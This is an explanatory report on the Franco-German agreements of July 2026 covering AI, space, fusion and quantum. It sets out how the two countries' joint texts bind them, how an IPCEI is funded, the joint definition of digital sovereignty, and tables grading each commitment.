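# The Franco-German technology agreements of July 2026 on AI, space, fusion and quantum

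## How France and Germany make joint agreements

The Franco-German technology agreements of July 2026 are political texts in which France and Germany promise to work together on artificial intelligence (AI), space, nuclear fusion and quantum technology. The two governments adopted them on 17 July, at a joint meeting of their cabinets in Augustusburg Palace at Brühl, near Cologne, and at a smaller meeting on defence at the nearby Nörvenich air base. At the air base they also promised to examine a sovereign European data and AI system for their armed forces. How far the texts commit either government depends on the two countries' rules and habits for making joint agreements.

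The common aim across these subjects is sovereignty. Technological sovereignty means that a country, or Europe as a whole, can obtain the technology it needs and keep it running even if a foreign supplier or government objects. Digital sovereignty applies the same idea to software, data, cloud computing and AI. It means being able to develop, use and control them without depending on anyone who could cut them off. It is a matter of degree, and the fuller definition that the two governments worked out in 2026 allows for open markets and trusted foreign partners.

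Governments might well want to end their dependence on China for rare-earth permanent magnets, which are used in electric car motors, wind turbines and guided weapons. China makes roughly nine tenths of the world's supply. When it began to require export licences for several rare earths in April 2025, some European car-parts makers had to stop production lines within weeks. The Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) agreed to bring together top executives from both countries to secure a European supply of these magnets. A ministry or army that relies on a cloud service or AI model running on a foreign company's servers can face a similar risk of losing access.

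### The two treaties and the two councils

Charles de Gaulle and Konrad Adenauer signed the Élysée Treaty in Paris on 22 January 1963. Much of it sets how often French and German officials meet. In the English translation, the United Nations Treaty Series' *Treaty concerning Franco-German co-operation* (1972), the leaders are to meet in principle at least twice a year, the foreign and defence ministers at least every three months, and the chiefs of staff every two months. The two governments are also to try to work jointly on weapons from the stage of drafting projects and financing plans.

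The Franco-German Ministerial Council grew out of the leaders' meetings. President Jacques Chirac and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder created it in January 2003, on the treaty's fortieth anniversary, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Franco-German Councils of Ministers* (2025). The president, the chancellor and "all or some" of their ministers sit on it, and the countries take turns hosting. The German Federal Ministry of Transport's *Franco-German cooperation* says that the two cabinets generally attend in full and that ministers also hold separate talks with their counterparts that day. The French ministry says the council meets once or twice a year. The July 2026 meeting was the 26th in twenty-three and a half years, an average of slightly more than one a year.

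In January 2019 President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel signed a second treaty at Aachen, which supplements the first. The German Federal Foreign Office's English text, *Treaty on Franco-German Cooperation and Integration*, requires the two governments to meet at least once a year. Each country has a Commissioner for Franco-German Cooperation, who prepares the councils, tracks how their decisions are carried out, and must report progress to the council and the parliaments.

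The Aachen treaty deals directly with technology in Article 21, which obliges the two countries to intensify their cooperation in research and digital transformation, "including in artificial intelligence and disruptive innovation", and to set up common funding mechanisms for joint research programmes. This duty is legally binding, but the article does not specify a sum, date or project, so the duty would be hard to breach.

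The Franco-German Defence and Security Council was created separately, by a protocol that the two countries added to the Élysée Treaty in January 1988. Its members are the heads of state and government and the foreign and defence ministers, and each country's most senior military officer attends by right (france-allemagne.fr, *Protokoll zum Vertrag vom 22. Januar 1963*, 1988). The council works out common defence concepts, decides on mixed units and joint exercises, and develops cooperation on armaments. Under the protocol, it meets at least twice a year and is supported by a binational secretariat in Paris. The Aachen treaty later made it the "political steering body" for the two countries' mutual defence commitments.

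Practice has fallen well short of this design. *Relancer les instances de coopération franco-allemandes en matière de défense* (Arnold and Schnitzler, 2024), by two researchers at think tanks in Berlin and Paris, found that the defence council had met at most once a year since 2008. The secretariat had not met for more than a decade, and three of the council's four working groups had stopped meeting, including the one on armaments. Arnold and Schnitzler argued that this was partly because the defence council was usually attached to the ministerial council. When the cabinets meet less often, so does the defence council, and there is too little time on the day for serious discussion. They recommended separating the two, but in July 2026 the leaders held both on the same day.

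The lapse of the armaments group matters for the military AI plan because a shared data system involves aircraft, vehicles and command posts, and a committee for any one programme would see only its own part. Arnold and Schnitzler explained that the group lapsed once each large programme, such as the joint tank and the joint combat aircraft, had its own steering committee, which left nobody looking at all the programmes together. The Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) seems to have recognised the problem, and set up a regular dialogue on all bilateral armament questions between the German state secretary for armament and innovation and the Délégué général pour l'armement, who heads French arms procurement.

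### What the papers bind a government to

Franco-German councils produce several kinds of document. Each council publishes a conclusion recording what the two sides agreed. The July 2026 ministerial council's conclusion covers subjects from satellites to online child protection. Ministers also sign declarations of intent, each on a single subject, such as the research ministers' declaration on fusion. Roadmaps and action plans set out next steps in order. Silicon Saxony's *BMFTR* (2026), a reprint of the German research ministry's press release, describes a research action plan that reviews work since 2025 and sets priorities for new measures.

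France and Germany use position papers and non-papers to influence decisions that others make. A position paper states the two governments' common view, as one did in July on the planned EU Quantum Act. A non-paper is an unofficial document that negotiators circulate to promote or test an idea, and they can drop it later without embarrassment. Neither kind changes any law, but both can carry weight in Brussels. Most EU laws need the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. France and Germany together have about a third of that population, so although they cannot pass a law by themselves, few laws pass easily when both oppose them.

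The differences between these titles hardly matter legally. The French Foreign Ministry's *Guide des bonnes pratiques en matière de négociation et de conclusion* (2020) classes action plans, roadmaps and records of conclusions with declarations of intent, as political commitments with no legal consequences. It adds that ignoring one can still badly damage the other government's trust, and recommends that officials carry them out in good faith. The treaty guidelines that the German Federal Foreign Office issued in January 2021 likewise call joint declarations of intent purely political instruments, and treat written records of talks as creating no obligations.

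Sabrina Schäfer and Florian Held, a former and a serving official of the German foreign office's treaty division, wrote in Völkerrechtsblog's *Memoranda of (Mis)Understandings (Part I)* (2021) that Germany was then signing about 15 non-binding arrangements a month. Any federal ministry can conclude one once the foreign office's lawyers have checked the draft for treaty language. France recommends a similar check, but admitted in its reply to a Council of Europe survey, *Réponse au questionnaire sur la pratique des États* (2025), that there are too many texts for its lawyers to see them all.

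An agreement's title does not settle whether it is legally binding. The International Court of Justice has held a "memorandum of understanding" between Kenya and Somalia to be a binding treaty. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on the development of international law, is drafting conclusions on this subject. Fife (2026) explained for its drafting committee, in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, that the test is whether the participants intended to bind themselves. If the text does not state this, a lawyer has to weigh the wording, the circumstances and later conduct together.

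Wording therefore matters, and the July texts do not fully follow the two countries' drafting conventions. The French Foreign Ministry reserves the French verbs for "decide" and "agree" for binding agreements. German practice also avoids "agree" in non-binding texts but, as Völkerrechtsblog reports, accepts "jointly decide", which the French guide rules out. Both July conclusions use "agree" repeatedly, but they lack the numbered articles, entry-into-force clause and dispute procedure expected in a treaty. Taken as a whole, they read as political texts, and neither government is likely to argue otherwise.

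Even if the promises do not differ in legal force, their verbs show how strong each one is. The Franco-German Defence and Security Council "agreed that the Franco-German Brigade takes part" in certain NATO exercises, which can be checked. The two countries "will define" a standard that lets combat aircraft of different makes work together, so a standard should eventually exist. In weaker promises, they "will explore" cooperation on missile defence and "will examine the development" of a European sovereign digital backbone, the shared military data, cloud and AI infrastructure. A study would fulfil the promise on the backbone even if it advised against building anything.

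### Who must act before money moves

The Franco-German Ministerial Council gave no funding figures in its passages on technology, which is normal for this type of text. The French Foreign Ministry allows a declaration of intent to mention only indicative amounts, and France told the Council of Europe that its government has no duty to inform or consult parliament about non-binding texts. This lets ministers agree faster, but without the parliamentary vote that could have funded the text.

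Binding agreements take longer because they may need parliamentary approval. When the two governments founded the defence council in 1988, Germany needed an act of parliament under Article 59 of its constitution, the Basic Law. The government's bill (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu den Protokollen vom 22. Januar 1988*) had a section on costs that covered even the secretariat's staff and equipment. In France, Article 53 of the constitution requires parliament to authorise certain classes of treaty, including those that commit public money. However, according to the Assemblée nationale's *La ratification des traités*, the Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on law, has accepted since 2011 that an agreement can skip parliament if it costs no more than the ordinary running expenses of the administrations concerned.

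The two parliaments decide on funding for the July promises through their annual budgets. The Bundestag passes a budget law and the French parliament a finance law, each for a calendar year. The first budgets that could provide new money for the promises are those for 2027, which the parliaments debate in the autumn of 2026. Work can start earlier where a ministry or an agency already has suitable funds, which favours research programmes and existing institutes over anything that has to be newly set up.

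The EU affects Franco-German projects through its budget and its control of national subsidies. Some projects, such as the planned IRIS² satellite constellation, draw on the EU budget, which the member governments and the European Parliament decide within a plan that normally covers seven years. The next plan starts in 2028, and France and Germany said in July that they wanted to conclude the negotiations on it in 2026. Under Articles 107 and 108 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a government must notify the European Commission and wait for approval before giving a company aid that distorts competition in the single market. General exemptions cover smaller grants and much research funding, but usually not a large subsidy for a chip plant or an AI project.

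### How an IPCEI works

Those subsidy rules are less strict for an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI), a large joint project that several states support. The Commission allows more generous aid than usual because the benefits should reach beyond the companies and countries that take part. The Franco-German Ministerial Council named industrial AI, semiconductors and nuclear technologies, including fusion, as fields where the two countries cooperate in this framework. The money comes mainly from national budgets, as there is no EU fund for IPCEIs.

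Governments start an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI) by agreeing on a field and looking for partners. The criteria that the Commission published in 2021 normally require at least four member states, so France and Germany cannot run an ordinary IPCEI as a pair. Every other member state must also have a genuine chance to join.

Each participating state then invites companies to apply and selects the projects it is willing to pay for, by its own criteria and within its own budget. A company that its government does not select may still join as an associated partner, but it gets no grant under the IPCEI rules. Next, the selected companies from all countries meet to fit their projects together, because the Commission wants an integrated project in which, for example, one firm manufactures the chips that another designs. The states describe the integrated project in a common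 document and send it to the Commission with a file on each company.

The Commission's competition officials examine the files, often over many months and with several rounds of questions. They check that the work goes beyond the state of the art, that companies will share results with others, and that each firm puts in substantial money of its own. Aid can cover research and the first industrial use of a new technology, but not mass production.

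Finally, the officials check that the grant does not exceed the "funding gap". Suppose a pilot line costs €100 million and the company expects it to earn €70 million, both in today's money. Without aid, the company would lose €30 million and so would not build the line. That loss is the funding gap, and the state may pay up to that amount. If the company would otherwise have carried out a less ambitious project, the officials compare the two and count only the difference. Larger grants usually include a clawback, which requires the company to return part of the aid if the line earns much more than forecast.

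Each state can sign the grants and pay its own companies only after the European Commission approves the aid. In June 2023 the Commission approved an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI) on microelectronics and communication technologies, which allowed 14 states, including France and Germany, to give up to €8.1 billion in total to 56 companies. The amount each company received still depended on its own government's budget.

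## From Toulon to VivaTech, August 2025 to June 2026

France and Germany prepared the July 2026 agreements over eleven months. The work began in the French port of Toulon, where the 25th Franco-German Ministerial Council met on 29 August 2025 and adopted a joint economic agenda. Chancellor Friedrich Merz told the press afterwards, "The Franco-German engine has started up again", according to the German Federal Government's *Together for freedom, security and prosperity* (2025).

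### The Toulon agenda

That week President Donald Trump had threatened countries that regulate or tax digital services with tariffs and limits on American chip exports. President Emmanuel Macron replied in Toulon that such measures would amount to coercion and that Europeans would have to respond, according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*. He also conceded that Europe depended on others for cloud technology.

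Eight working groups had drafted the agenda. Its German version, the Federal Government's *Deutsch-französische Wirtschaftsagenda* (2025), lists 27 flagship projects, from power lines across the Rhine to labour policy. Nine deal with advanced technology or digital sovereignty.

On AI, the two countries promised to take a leading role in a planned Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI). They also wanted to support groups of companies and researchers that build joint foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI applications run. In quantum computing, they chose to focus on software and industrial uses. For space, they planned a joint roadmap and a task force to prepare for the European Space Agency's ministerial conference and the EU budget talks. They would also look for interim satellite capacity until IRIS² is ready. None of the 27 flagship projects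 concerned fusion, although it became one of the main subjects in July 2026.

Much of this was a commitment to further study. A task force under Jörg Kukies, a former German finance minister, and Christian Noyer, a former governor of the Banque de France, was to report by the end of 2025 on how to improve start-up financing. France agreed to ask experts whether it needed a new initiative for breakthrough innovation, for which Germany already had an agency, SPRIND. The resulting Franco-German task force delivered its report in June 2026. Its main demand, according to SPRIND's *Is a French Agency for Breakthrough Innovations Coming Soon?* (2026), was that France create a body that could work directly with the German agency, offer similar kinds of funding and make decisions as quickly.

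The agenda attached no sums to its technology projects, and a footnote to that chapter makes any new measure that costs money subject to available funds. Where the two governments disagreed, the drafters found wording that both could sign. Macron said in Toulon that France and Germany had settled their old dispute over whether EU rules should treat nuclear power like other low-carbon energy. Agence Europe pointed out that the text was more cautious, promising only to develop "common perspectives" that could lead to joint proposals.

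Two of the less conspicuous items turned out to matter most: the governments agreed to hold a European summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin that November, and to write a common definition of the term and a method for measuring how dependent administrations and companies are. In July 2026 the two cabinets welcomed "significant progress" on the whole agenda and said they would continue its flagship projects (German Federal Government, 2026).

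### The Berlin summit and the partnership with Mistral and SAP

The two digital ministries hosted the summit on 18 November 2025. Merz and Macron attended, as did Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, and ministers from 23 EU states. Companies pledged more than €12 billion in private investment in Europe's digital economy, according to the German Federal Government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*. The governments mainly promised to buy European digital products. Merz wanted the state to become an "anchor customer", meaning a large and reliable buyer whose orders help a supplier grow.

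Merz promised the federal administration sovereign digital workplaces within three years but left open whether that meant giving up Microsoft Office, according to Heise's *Sovereignty Summit*. Parts of his Chancellery already used openDesk, a German open-source office package closely related to the French government's La Suite numérique.

At the summit, the two governments also wanted the EU to postpone some of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by twelve months and to ease parts of its data protection law. They set up a Digital Sovereignty Task Force to define measurable indicators and make recommendations in 2026, according to CADE's *European leaders advance coordinated push for digital sovereignty at Berlin summit*. They singled out frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, as a field where Europe needed to become more competitive.

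The most concrete announcement concerned two companies, the French AI developer Mistral AI and the German business software maker SAP. The governments said that they intended to form a public-private partnership with both to bring AI into public administration. It has four parts, which the German digital ministry set out in BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025):

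- a joint version, with built-in AI, of the software that an administration uses to run its budget, purchasing and staff records
- automation of financial work such as sorting invoices and checking accounts
- AI agents that help civil servants to draft texts or check rules, and others that guide citizens through forms
- shared laboratories and training for staff

A board chaired by ministers from both countries was to steer the work. The two governments and the two companies were to sign a binding framework agreement on governance, scope and financing by mid-2026, and administrations would then introduce selected applications between 2026 and 2030. Until such an agreement exists, the partnership is an announced intention with no known budget. In June 2026 the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said the first applications proved that sovereign European AI can meet the needs of administrations.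 The press release that carried her remarks, BMDS's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026), does not mention a signed agreement.

David Amiel, then the French minister for the civil service, said more than 80 percent of digital tools were designed, operated or controlled outside Europe. New accounting software and AI assistants would replace only some of them, so the partnership would not by itself end the dependence that worried the ministers. The governments left it open to other European suppliers, which reduces the risk of replacing dependence on a few American companies with dependence on two European ones.

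### What changed in June 2026

On 8 June, German officials announced that Merz and Macron had given up the joint fighter jet at the centre of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a €100 billion project that Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel had launched in 2017. The jet was to replace the French Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighters, and to operate with drones through a secure data network called the combat cloud.

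The project failed partly because the companies could not agree on who was in charge. Dassault Aviation represented France, and Airbus represented Germany and Spain. At the time of the Toulon meeting, when both governments still backed the project, DW reported that France wanted to lead, arguing that its companies had more expertise, while Germany wanted work and technology divided more evenly. The Jerusalem Post's *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* lists access to intellectual property among the disputes.

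The two air forces also wanted different aircraft. Merz said Germany did not need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). France needs both capabilities, and a better division of work between the companies would not have removed that difference.

The combat cloud survived. Space War's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan* quotes a German official who called it the "actual core of FCAS" and compared it to a nervous system connecting aircraft and drones. Rinke cites a European source who described keeping the FCAS name for the remaining parts as a way to save face. These accounts can both be true, because a common data network becomes more useful once the countries fly different aircraft, and it is also the piece of the project that their leaders can still present as joint. This helps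 to explain why military data and AI were so prominent at Nörvenich five weeks later.

Four days after the FCAS news, the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, both inside the United States and abroad, from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not easily sort users by nationality on a shared cloud service. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier.

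By several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models. Earlier controls had covered chips and other hardware. Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company believed the concern involved a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July, still without explaining them.

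The interruption lasted less than three weeks and affected two models, so it probably did little direct damage to Europe. But it made the argument for digital sovereignty much easier to explain. A European company or ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model on a Friday night because of a decision in which its own government had no say. A contract with Anthropic or an alliance with the United States would not have prevented this.

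France also committed an extra €655 million to AI in June. This was national funding rather than a joint fund, but it meant that France went into the July meeting with money as well as plans.

Time was running short, because France elects a new president in spring 2027 and Macron, after two consecutive terms, cannot stand again. Wired-Gov's *The Priorities of a New Franco-German Covenant* (2025) warned that by the summer of 2026 France would be too absorbed in the election for large European projects. The July council met in that period. Several of the plans need support for much longer, and a new president could drop a political text without breaking any law. The applications from the Mistral and SAP partnership are due to keep arriving until 2030, and the next long-term EU budget only begins in 2028.

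French politics had been unstable from the start. Czymmeck and Fricke asked in *The Franco-German Ministerial Council amid an unpredictable ‘rentrée politique’ in France* how the Franco-German engine was supposed to run "without French fuel". Ten days after Toulon, the National Assembly voted out the prime minister, François Bayrou, yet the Berlin summit went ahead on schedule. That is some evidence that the cooperation can survive a change of government in Paris. But Macron, who had been its main French sponsor, stayed in office throughout, so the 2027 election is a harder test.

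### The joint paper on digital sovereignty

On 17 June 2026, at VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris, the two digital ministers presented the definition promised in Toulon. Germany was the fair's partner country that year. Officials from the German digital ministry, the Chancellery and the French economy ministry's directorate for enterprise had worked on the text for months, so the American order of 12 June did not prompt it, but the order gave the ministers a fresh example.

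The paper defines digital sovereignty as the ability to make, supply, use, modify and control digital technology, including hardware, independently and securely. The aim is for the EU, a state, an administration or a private organisation to keep the final decision over its own activities. The definition covers both protection against foreign pressure and the ability to build competitive products. A country that banned risky foreign software without having a replacement would not be sovereign in this sense.

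The officials divided this into six dimensions, each with its own criteria. They let strength in one dimension offset weakness in another, depending on the context, and wanted stricter requirements where risk is higher.

Suppose a ministry needs a cloud service and receives two offers. Firm A is European and runs open-source software. Firm B is the European subsidiary of an American group, with data centres in the EU. The table shows one criterion from each dimension and how an official might score each firm on it from 0 to 5. The scores are invented because the paper contains no scoring system.

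| Dimension | One of its criteria | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to implement and enforce | The provider's top holding company has its headquarters in the EU or, under certain conditions, in a trusted partner state | 5 | 2 |
| Capability to design, deploy and use technologies | There are enough skills to buy, develop and operate the system | 2 | 5 |
| Economic value creation | Core development and critical support take place in the EU | 4 | 2 |
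| Protection of data | Safeguards protect sensitive data against the effects of foreign laws | 4 | 2 |
| Substitutability and interoperability | The customer has a workable plan for leaving | 4 | 3 |
| Infrastructure resilience | Components come from diversified and reliable supply chains | 1 | 4 |
| Total, all dimensions equal | | 20 | 18 |

Firm B loses points on enforcement and data because American authorities can order its parent company to hand over data or stop a service, even if the servers are in Frankfurt. It gains points on skills because the ministry's staff already know its products. Firm A does badly on resilience because it buys all its servers from one manufacturer.

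With equal weights, Firm A wins narrowly. If the service will hold medical files, the official might count enforcement and data protection double, and Firm A wins by 29 to 22. For a website with public information, secrecy matters less, so the official might count skills and resilience double instead, and Firm B wins by 27 to 23. The method is meant to let the same two offers lead to different contracts.

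The paper is not legally binding. It does not oblige any state to invest or spend anything extra, and any public money for applying its criteria has to go through the normal budget process. It also excludes defence and national security, which EU law reserves to the member states. The criteria therefore do not apply to the military data system that the two countries later promised to examine, or to intelligence services' move away from the American data company Palantir.

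### Arguments over the paper

The best argument for the paper is that France and Germany can now negotiate in Brussels from the same text. France had long wanted to bar providers subject to foreign law from the most sensitive cloud contracts, while Germany had been more hesitant. Both governments now want other EU countries to support the definition and put it into legislation, according to MLex's *Germany, France agree definition of digital sovereignty, relaunch tech forum* (2026). Their first target is the Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package, which includes a planned law on cloud computing and AI. If that law includes a version of the six dimensions, the paper's lack of legal force will matter much less.

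A graded test also works better than a yes-or-no label of sovereignty, because hardly any cloud service is European at every layer, including the chips. A strict rule would exclude almost everything or need many exceptions.

Critics can fairly ask whether the criteria are protectionist. The enforcement criteria favour providers with a European parent company, and the economic ones reward European jobs and research. Where a company's engineers live may affect who can repair a service in a crisis, but local employment is also a common argument for favouring domestic industry. The German internet industry association eco (2026) welcomed the criteria but warned against blanket country-of-origin rules and new barriers to market access.

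The two governments answered this charge in the paper. They rejected protectionism and isolation, promised to respect trade agreements, and left room for partners that uphold democracy, the rule of law and basic data protection. They also imposed no conditions on what private companies buy. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because they did not name any trusted partner. The paper leaves open whether an American cloud provider qualifies, and most of the money depends on that question.

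The test's looseness seems to be the more serious problem. As the cloud example shows, an official who prefers one supplier can often find weights that favour it. The paper also sets no minimum scores, so a provider with a dangerous weakness could still win on its strengths. The governments had promised measurable indicators after the Berlin summit. The paper suggests some things to measure, such as where a company's employees and research are located, but sets no thresholds for them.

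The paper defended this flexibility as a way to keep requirements proportionate and avoid needless paperwork. It also described itself as guidance for later laws, which could set firmer thresholds. It asked the Commission to define the highest protection standards for the most sensitive data, including protection against foreign laws, and so left the Commission to settle the hardest point, on which France and Germany had long disagreed.

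Organisations that liked the paper also wanted more from it. Stéfane Fermigier, co-president of the French open-source business association CNLL, found that it endorsed several principles his group had defended for at least eighteen months but omitted others entirely (Fermigier (2026), in *Commentaire — Sur le Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty*). Gaia-X, a European association that develops common rules for cloud and data services, supported the six dimensions and called for a move "from ambition to execution".

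Some of that work now falls to the Franco-German Forum for the Future, which the ministers relaunched at VivaTech on the same day. According to BMDS's *Franco-German Forum for the Future*, the two digital ministries coordinate the forum and involve companies, researchers and officials. Its first tasks are to draw up a shared catalogue of sovereign digital products and a common method for assessing Europe's critical dependencies. The catalogue could be useful quite soon, because a ministry that wants to replace an American product first has to know the alternatives.

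## What was adopted and signed on 17 July 2026

France and Germany adopted two conclusions on 17 July 2026. The Brühl conclusion contains the civil commitments on AI, space, fusion and quantum technology. The Nörvenich conclusion covers defence, including a promise to examine a shared military data and AI system. Ministers also signed four papers on research and technology that day.

### The two meetings

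The talks began on the evening of 16 July, when Merz welcomed Macron at Bensberg Castle near Cologne before a first working meeting between the delegations (Bundesregierung, *Photo series*, 2026). The next morning the two leaders flew by helicopter to Nörvenich. Meanwhile, German ministers were due to meet their French counterparts one to one at the palace in Brühl, according to Augustusburg Palace's programme (2026).

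The defence council met in a hangar at the air base. Besides the two leaders, the German defence ministry named as participants the defence ministers, Catherine Vautrin and Boris Pistorius, and the foreign ministers, Jean-Noël Barrot and Johann Wadephul. The press release, BMVg's *Deutsch-Französischer Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrat stärkt strategische Zusammenarbeit von Deutschland und Frankreich* (2026), opens with nuclear cooperation. Two nuclear-capable French Rafale jets and two German Eurofighters had refuelled in the air on the way to the base, which the ministry called a step towards closer cooperation.

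The palace had scheduled Macron's official welcome for 11 o'clock, with the full council to follow. The group photograph there shows ten members of each government besides the leaders, including both countries' research and digital ministers. Those ministers are responsible for the civil definition of digital sovereignty, but they do not belong to the defence council and so had no seat at the meeting that adopted the military data plan.

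### Where each subject stands

The Brühl conclusion has three parts, on the economy, the European Union and society. Most of the technology commitments are in the first part, under headings for space, innovation and digital policy. AI safety is in the third, next to the protection of children online.

Both conclusions cover space. In Brühl the two cabinets dealt with IRIS² and the radio frequencies that satellites need, and at Nörvenich the defence council dealt with reconnaissance, early warning and launches of military satellites. Both texts also use the word "backbone", but in the Brühl text it describes IRIS² as the data link of a future European space system, while the "sovereign digital backbone" in the Nörvenich text is the military data system.

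### The four signed papers

Dorothee Bär, the German minister for research, technology and space, signed all four papers for Germany. The German research ministry's announcement, which Silicon Saxony reprinted, gives the French signatories:

- Joint Research Action Plan: Philippe Baptiste, minister for research and space
- Joint Declaration of Intent on Fusion Research: Baptiste
- roadmap on breakthrough innovation: Roland Lescure, economy minister
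- position paper on the EU Quantum Act: Baptiste and Anne Le Hénanff, minister for AI and digital technology

The Brühl conclusion does not record all of these signatures. It describes only the fusion declaration and the quantum paper as "signed today". It lists the innovation roadmap as "announced today" and does not mention the research action plan.

The two conclusions are the day's main joint texts on the planned European frontier AI laboratory, the AI safety institutes and the military backbone. None of the four papers is devoted to any of these plans. The defence text is a council conclusion and its published version carries no signatures, although The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (2026) called it a signed declaration. The Brühl text also refers to four joint non-papers, all on IRIS² or satellite frequencies, which contain much of the detail on space.

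The German government put both conclusions online, and the contents of the quantum paper were public by the end of July. *EU Quantum Act needs procurement, funding, governance focus, say France and Germany* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reports that the two governments wanted the Act to follow seven priorities, including public procurement, financing, governance and international cooperation. Listing financing as a priority for the EU law did not commit France or Germany to provide money of their own.

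The research ministry's announcement gave no funding amounts for any of the four papers. The full texts could still contain figures, because this kind of paper can have long annexes. For example, the annexes to the two research ministries' 2025 research roadmap (BMFTR / MESR (2025)), published on the French ministry's website in September 2025, set out fields of action for AI research.

### What each commitment requires

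The first table covers the technology commitments that the Franco-German Ministerial Council adopted in Brühl. A commitment counts as an action if it should lead to something an outsider can check, such as a new organisation or a finished document. A promise to cooperate more closely, study a question or defend a common position counts as an intention. No entry includes a sum of money.

DFKI in Germany and Inria in France are large research institutes for AI and computer science. INESIA is France's national institute for AI evaluation and security.

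| Commitment in Brühl | Wording | Who is responsible | Deadline | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position paper on the EU Quantum Act | "signed today" | Research ministers and the French digital minister | Done | Action |
| Framework for fusion cooperation | "are establishing" | Research ministers | None | Action |
| Joint challenges for breakthrough innovation | "have agreed on a roadmap" | SPRIND and a planned French agency | None | Action |
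| European Frontier AI initiative | "will focus on structuring" its entities | Not named | "in the very short term" | Action |
| Industrial AI | "will drive" the IPCEI and "identify" model uses | Not named | None | Action |
| Joint AI research | "commit to deepen and expand" | DFKI and Inria | None | Intention |
| AI safety | "have agreed to step up" cooperation | INESIA and its German counterpart | None | Intention |
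| Data centres | "will deepen" cooperation | Not named | None | Intention |
| EU Tech Sovereignty Package | "are joining forces" | Not named | None | Intention |
| Principles for IRIS² | "agree on" | High-level working group on space | None | Intention |
| Access to the 2 GHz satellite band | "agree" | Not named | None | Intention |
| The UN telecommunications agency's role in space | "will support" | Not named | Paris summit, 9–10 September 2026 | Intention |
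| Critical space technologies | "will deepen" cooperation | Not named | None | Intention |

The frontier AI initiative has the most pressing timetable. Its legal entities are due in the "very short term", and the governments expected a third EU country to join before the end of the summer. Because the latter is a forecast of another country's decision, France and Germany would not be breaking a promise if it didn't happen by then.

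The two governments did set dates elsewhere in the same text. They wanted the EU to adopt a new European company form by the end of the year and the member states to reach a common position on capital markets by October. Both matters already had an EU timetable. Most of the technology projects still lacked a budget or an organisation to run them, so any date for them would have been a guess.

The Franco-German Defence and Security Council set no deadline, funding amount or separate responsible body for any of the technology commitments in its defence text. The new dialogue between the two countries' armaments chiefs will cover all of them. The second table, which leaves out missiles and missile defence, therefore needs fewer columns.

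| Commitment at Nörvenich | Wording | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for connecting combat aircraft and drones | "will define" | Action |
| Networked combat for future tanks and unmanned vehicles | "will investigate" and bring to proof of concept | Action |
| Sovereign digital backbone | "will examine" | Intention |
| Links between IRIS² and Germany's planned satellite constellation | "will actively explore" | Intention |
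| Reconnaissance satellites | "will continue and intensify" | Intention |
| European rockets for military satellites | "intensify efforts" | Intention |
| Active defence in space | "agree to scrutinize opportunities" | Intention |
| Missile early warning (the JEWEL initiative) | "will continue the implementation" | Intention |

Across both tables, 7 of the 21 commitments are actions, though the distinction between actions and intentions is not always clear. A "framework" for fusion could be a substantial programme or a few meetings a year, and the joint innovation challenges depend on France first creating its agency. Some of the intentions may produce more than the actions. Inria and DFKI already work together and can do more without waiting for a new institution, whereas the frontier AI laboratory needs a legal form, staff and a lot of computing power before it can start.

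The German government (Bundesregierung) marked its own versions, *Schlussfolgerungen des 26. Deutsch-Französischen Ministerrats* (2026) and *Schlussfolgerungen des Deutsch-Französischen Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrats* (2026), as courtesy translations. The defence text translates "investigate", "assess", "examine" and "actively explore" all as *prüfen*, roughly "to examine". So the choice of "actively explore" for connecting satellites and "examine" for the backbone is weak evidence that the governments care more about the satellites. The German translation does preserve the distinction between examining something and defining or establishing it.

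### No money in either text

The Brühl conclusion contains no monetary figures. The only one in the Nörvenich conclusion is €90 billion, for a loan to Ukraine whose adoption the two governments welcomed.

France and Germany normally fund joint research equally, and each pays its own costs. The German government explained this in its answer to a parliamentary question, the Bundestag's *Zum Stand deutsch-französischer Forschungskooperationen* (2026), published on 16 July, the day before the councils met. A joint text does not create a joint fund, so a French laboratory and a German one working on the same AI project would each apply for money in their own country.

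"Equally" need not mean identical amounts. HIPOBAT, a joint programme on high-performance batteries that the cabinets called a success in Brühl, receives about €10 million in total from Germany and about €7 million from France. The German government listed 24 of the largest shared Franco-German civil research projects, and only three were purely bilateral: HIPOBAT, a polar research station on Svalbard, and the Centre Marc Bloch, a research centre in Berlin. None of the three is an AI, fusion or quantum project. The other 21, such as the particle physics laboratory CERN, involve more countries.

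The question came from the AfD, a German far-right opposition party. Its members cited the defence expert Markus Kerber, who accuses France of using nominally equal projects to raise German money for development under French leadership. In research, each country pays for itself, which limits this risk because German grants mostly stay with German institutions, but does not determine who benefits from the results. The government said that the partners in each project settle patents, licences and data access in their own contract. It also declined to estimate the economic benefit of individual projects, so its answer neither confirms nor refutes Kerber's accusation as it applies to research.

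Under the rule, the July plans have no common fund, so if one parliament cuts its share, the other country must pay more, find another partner or accept a smaller project.

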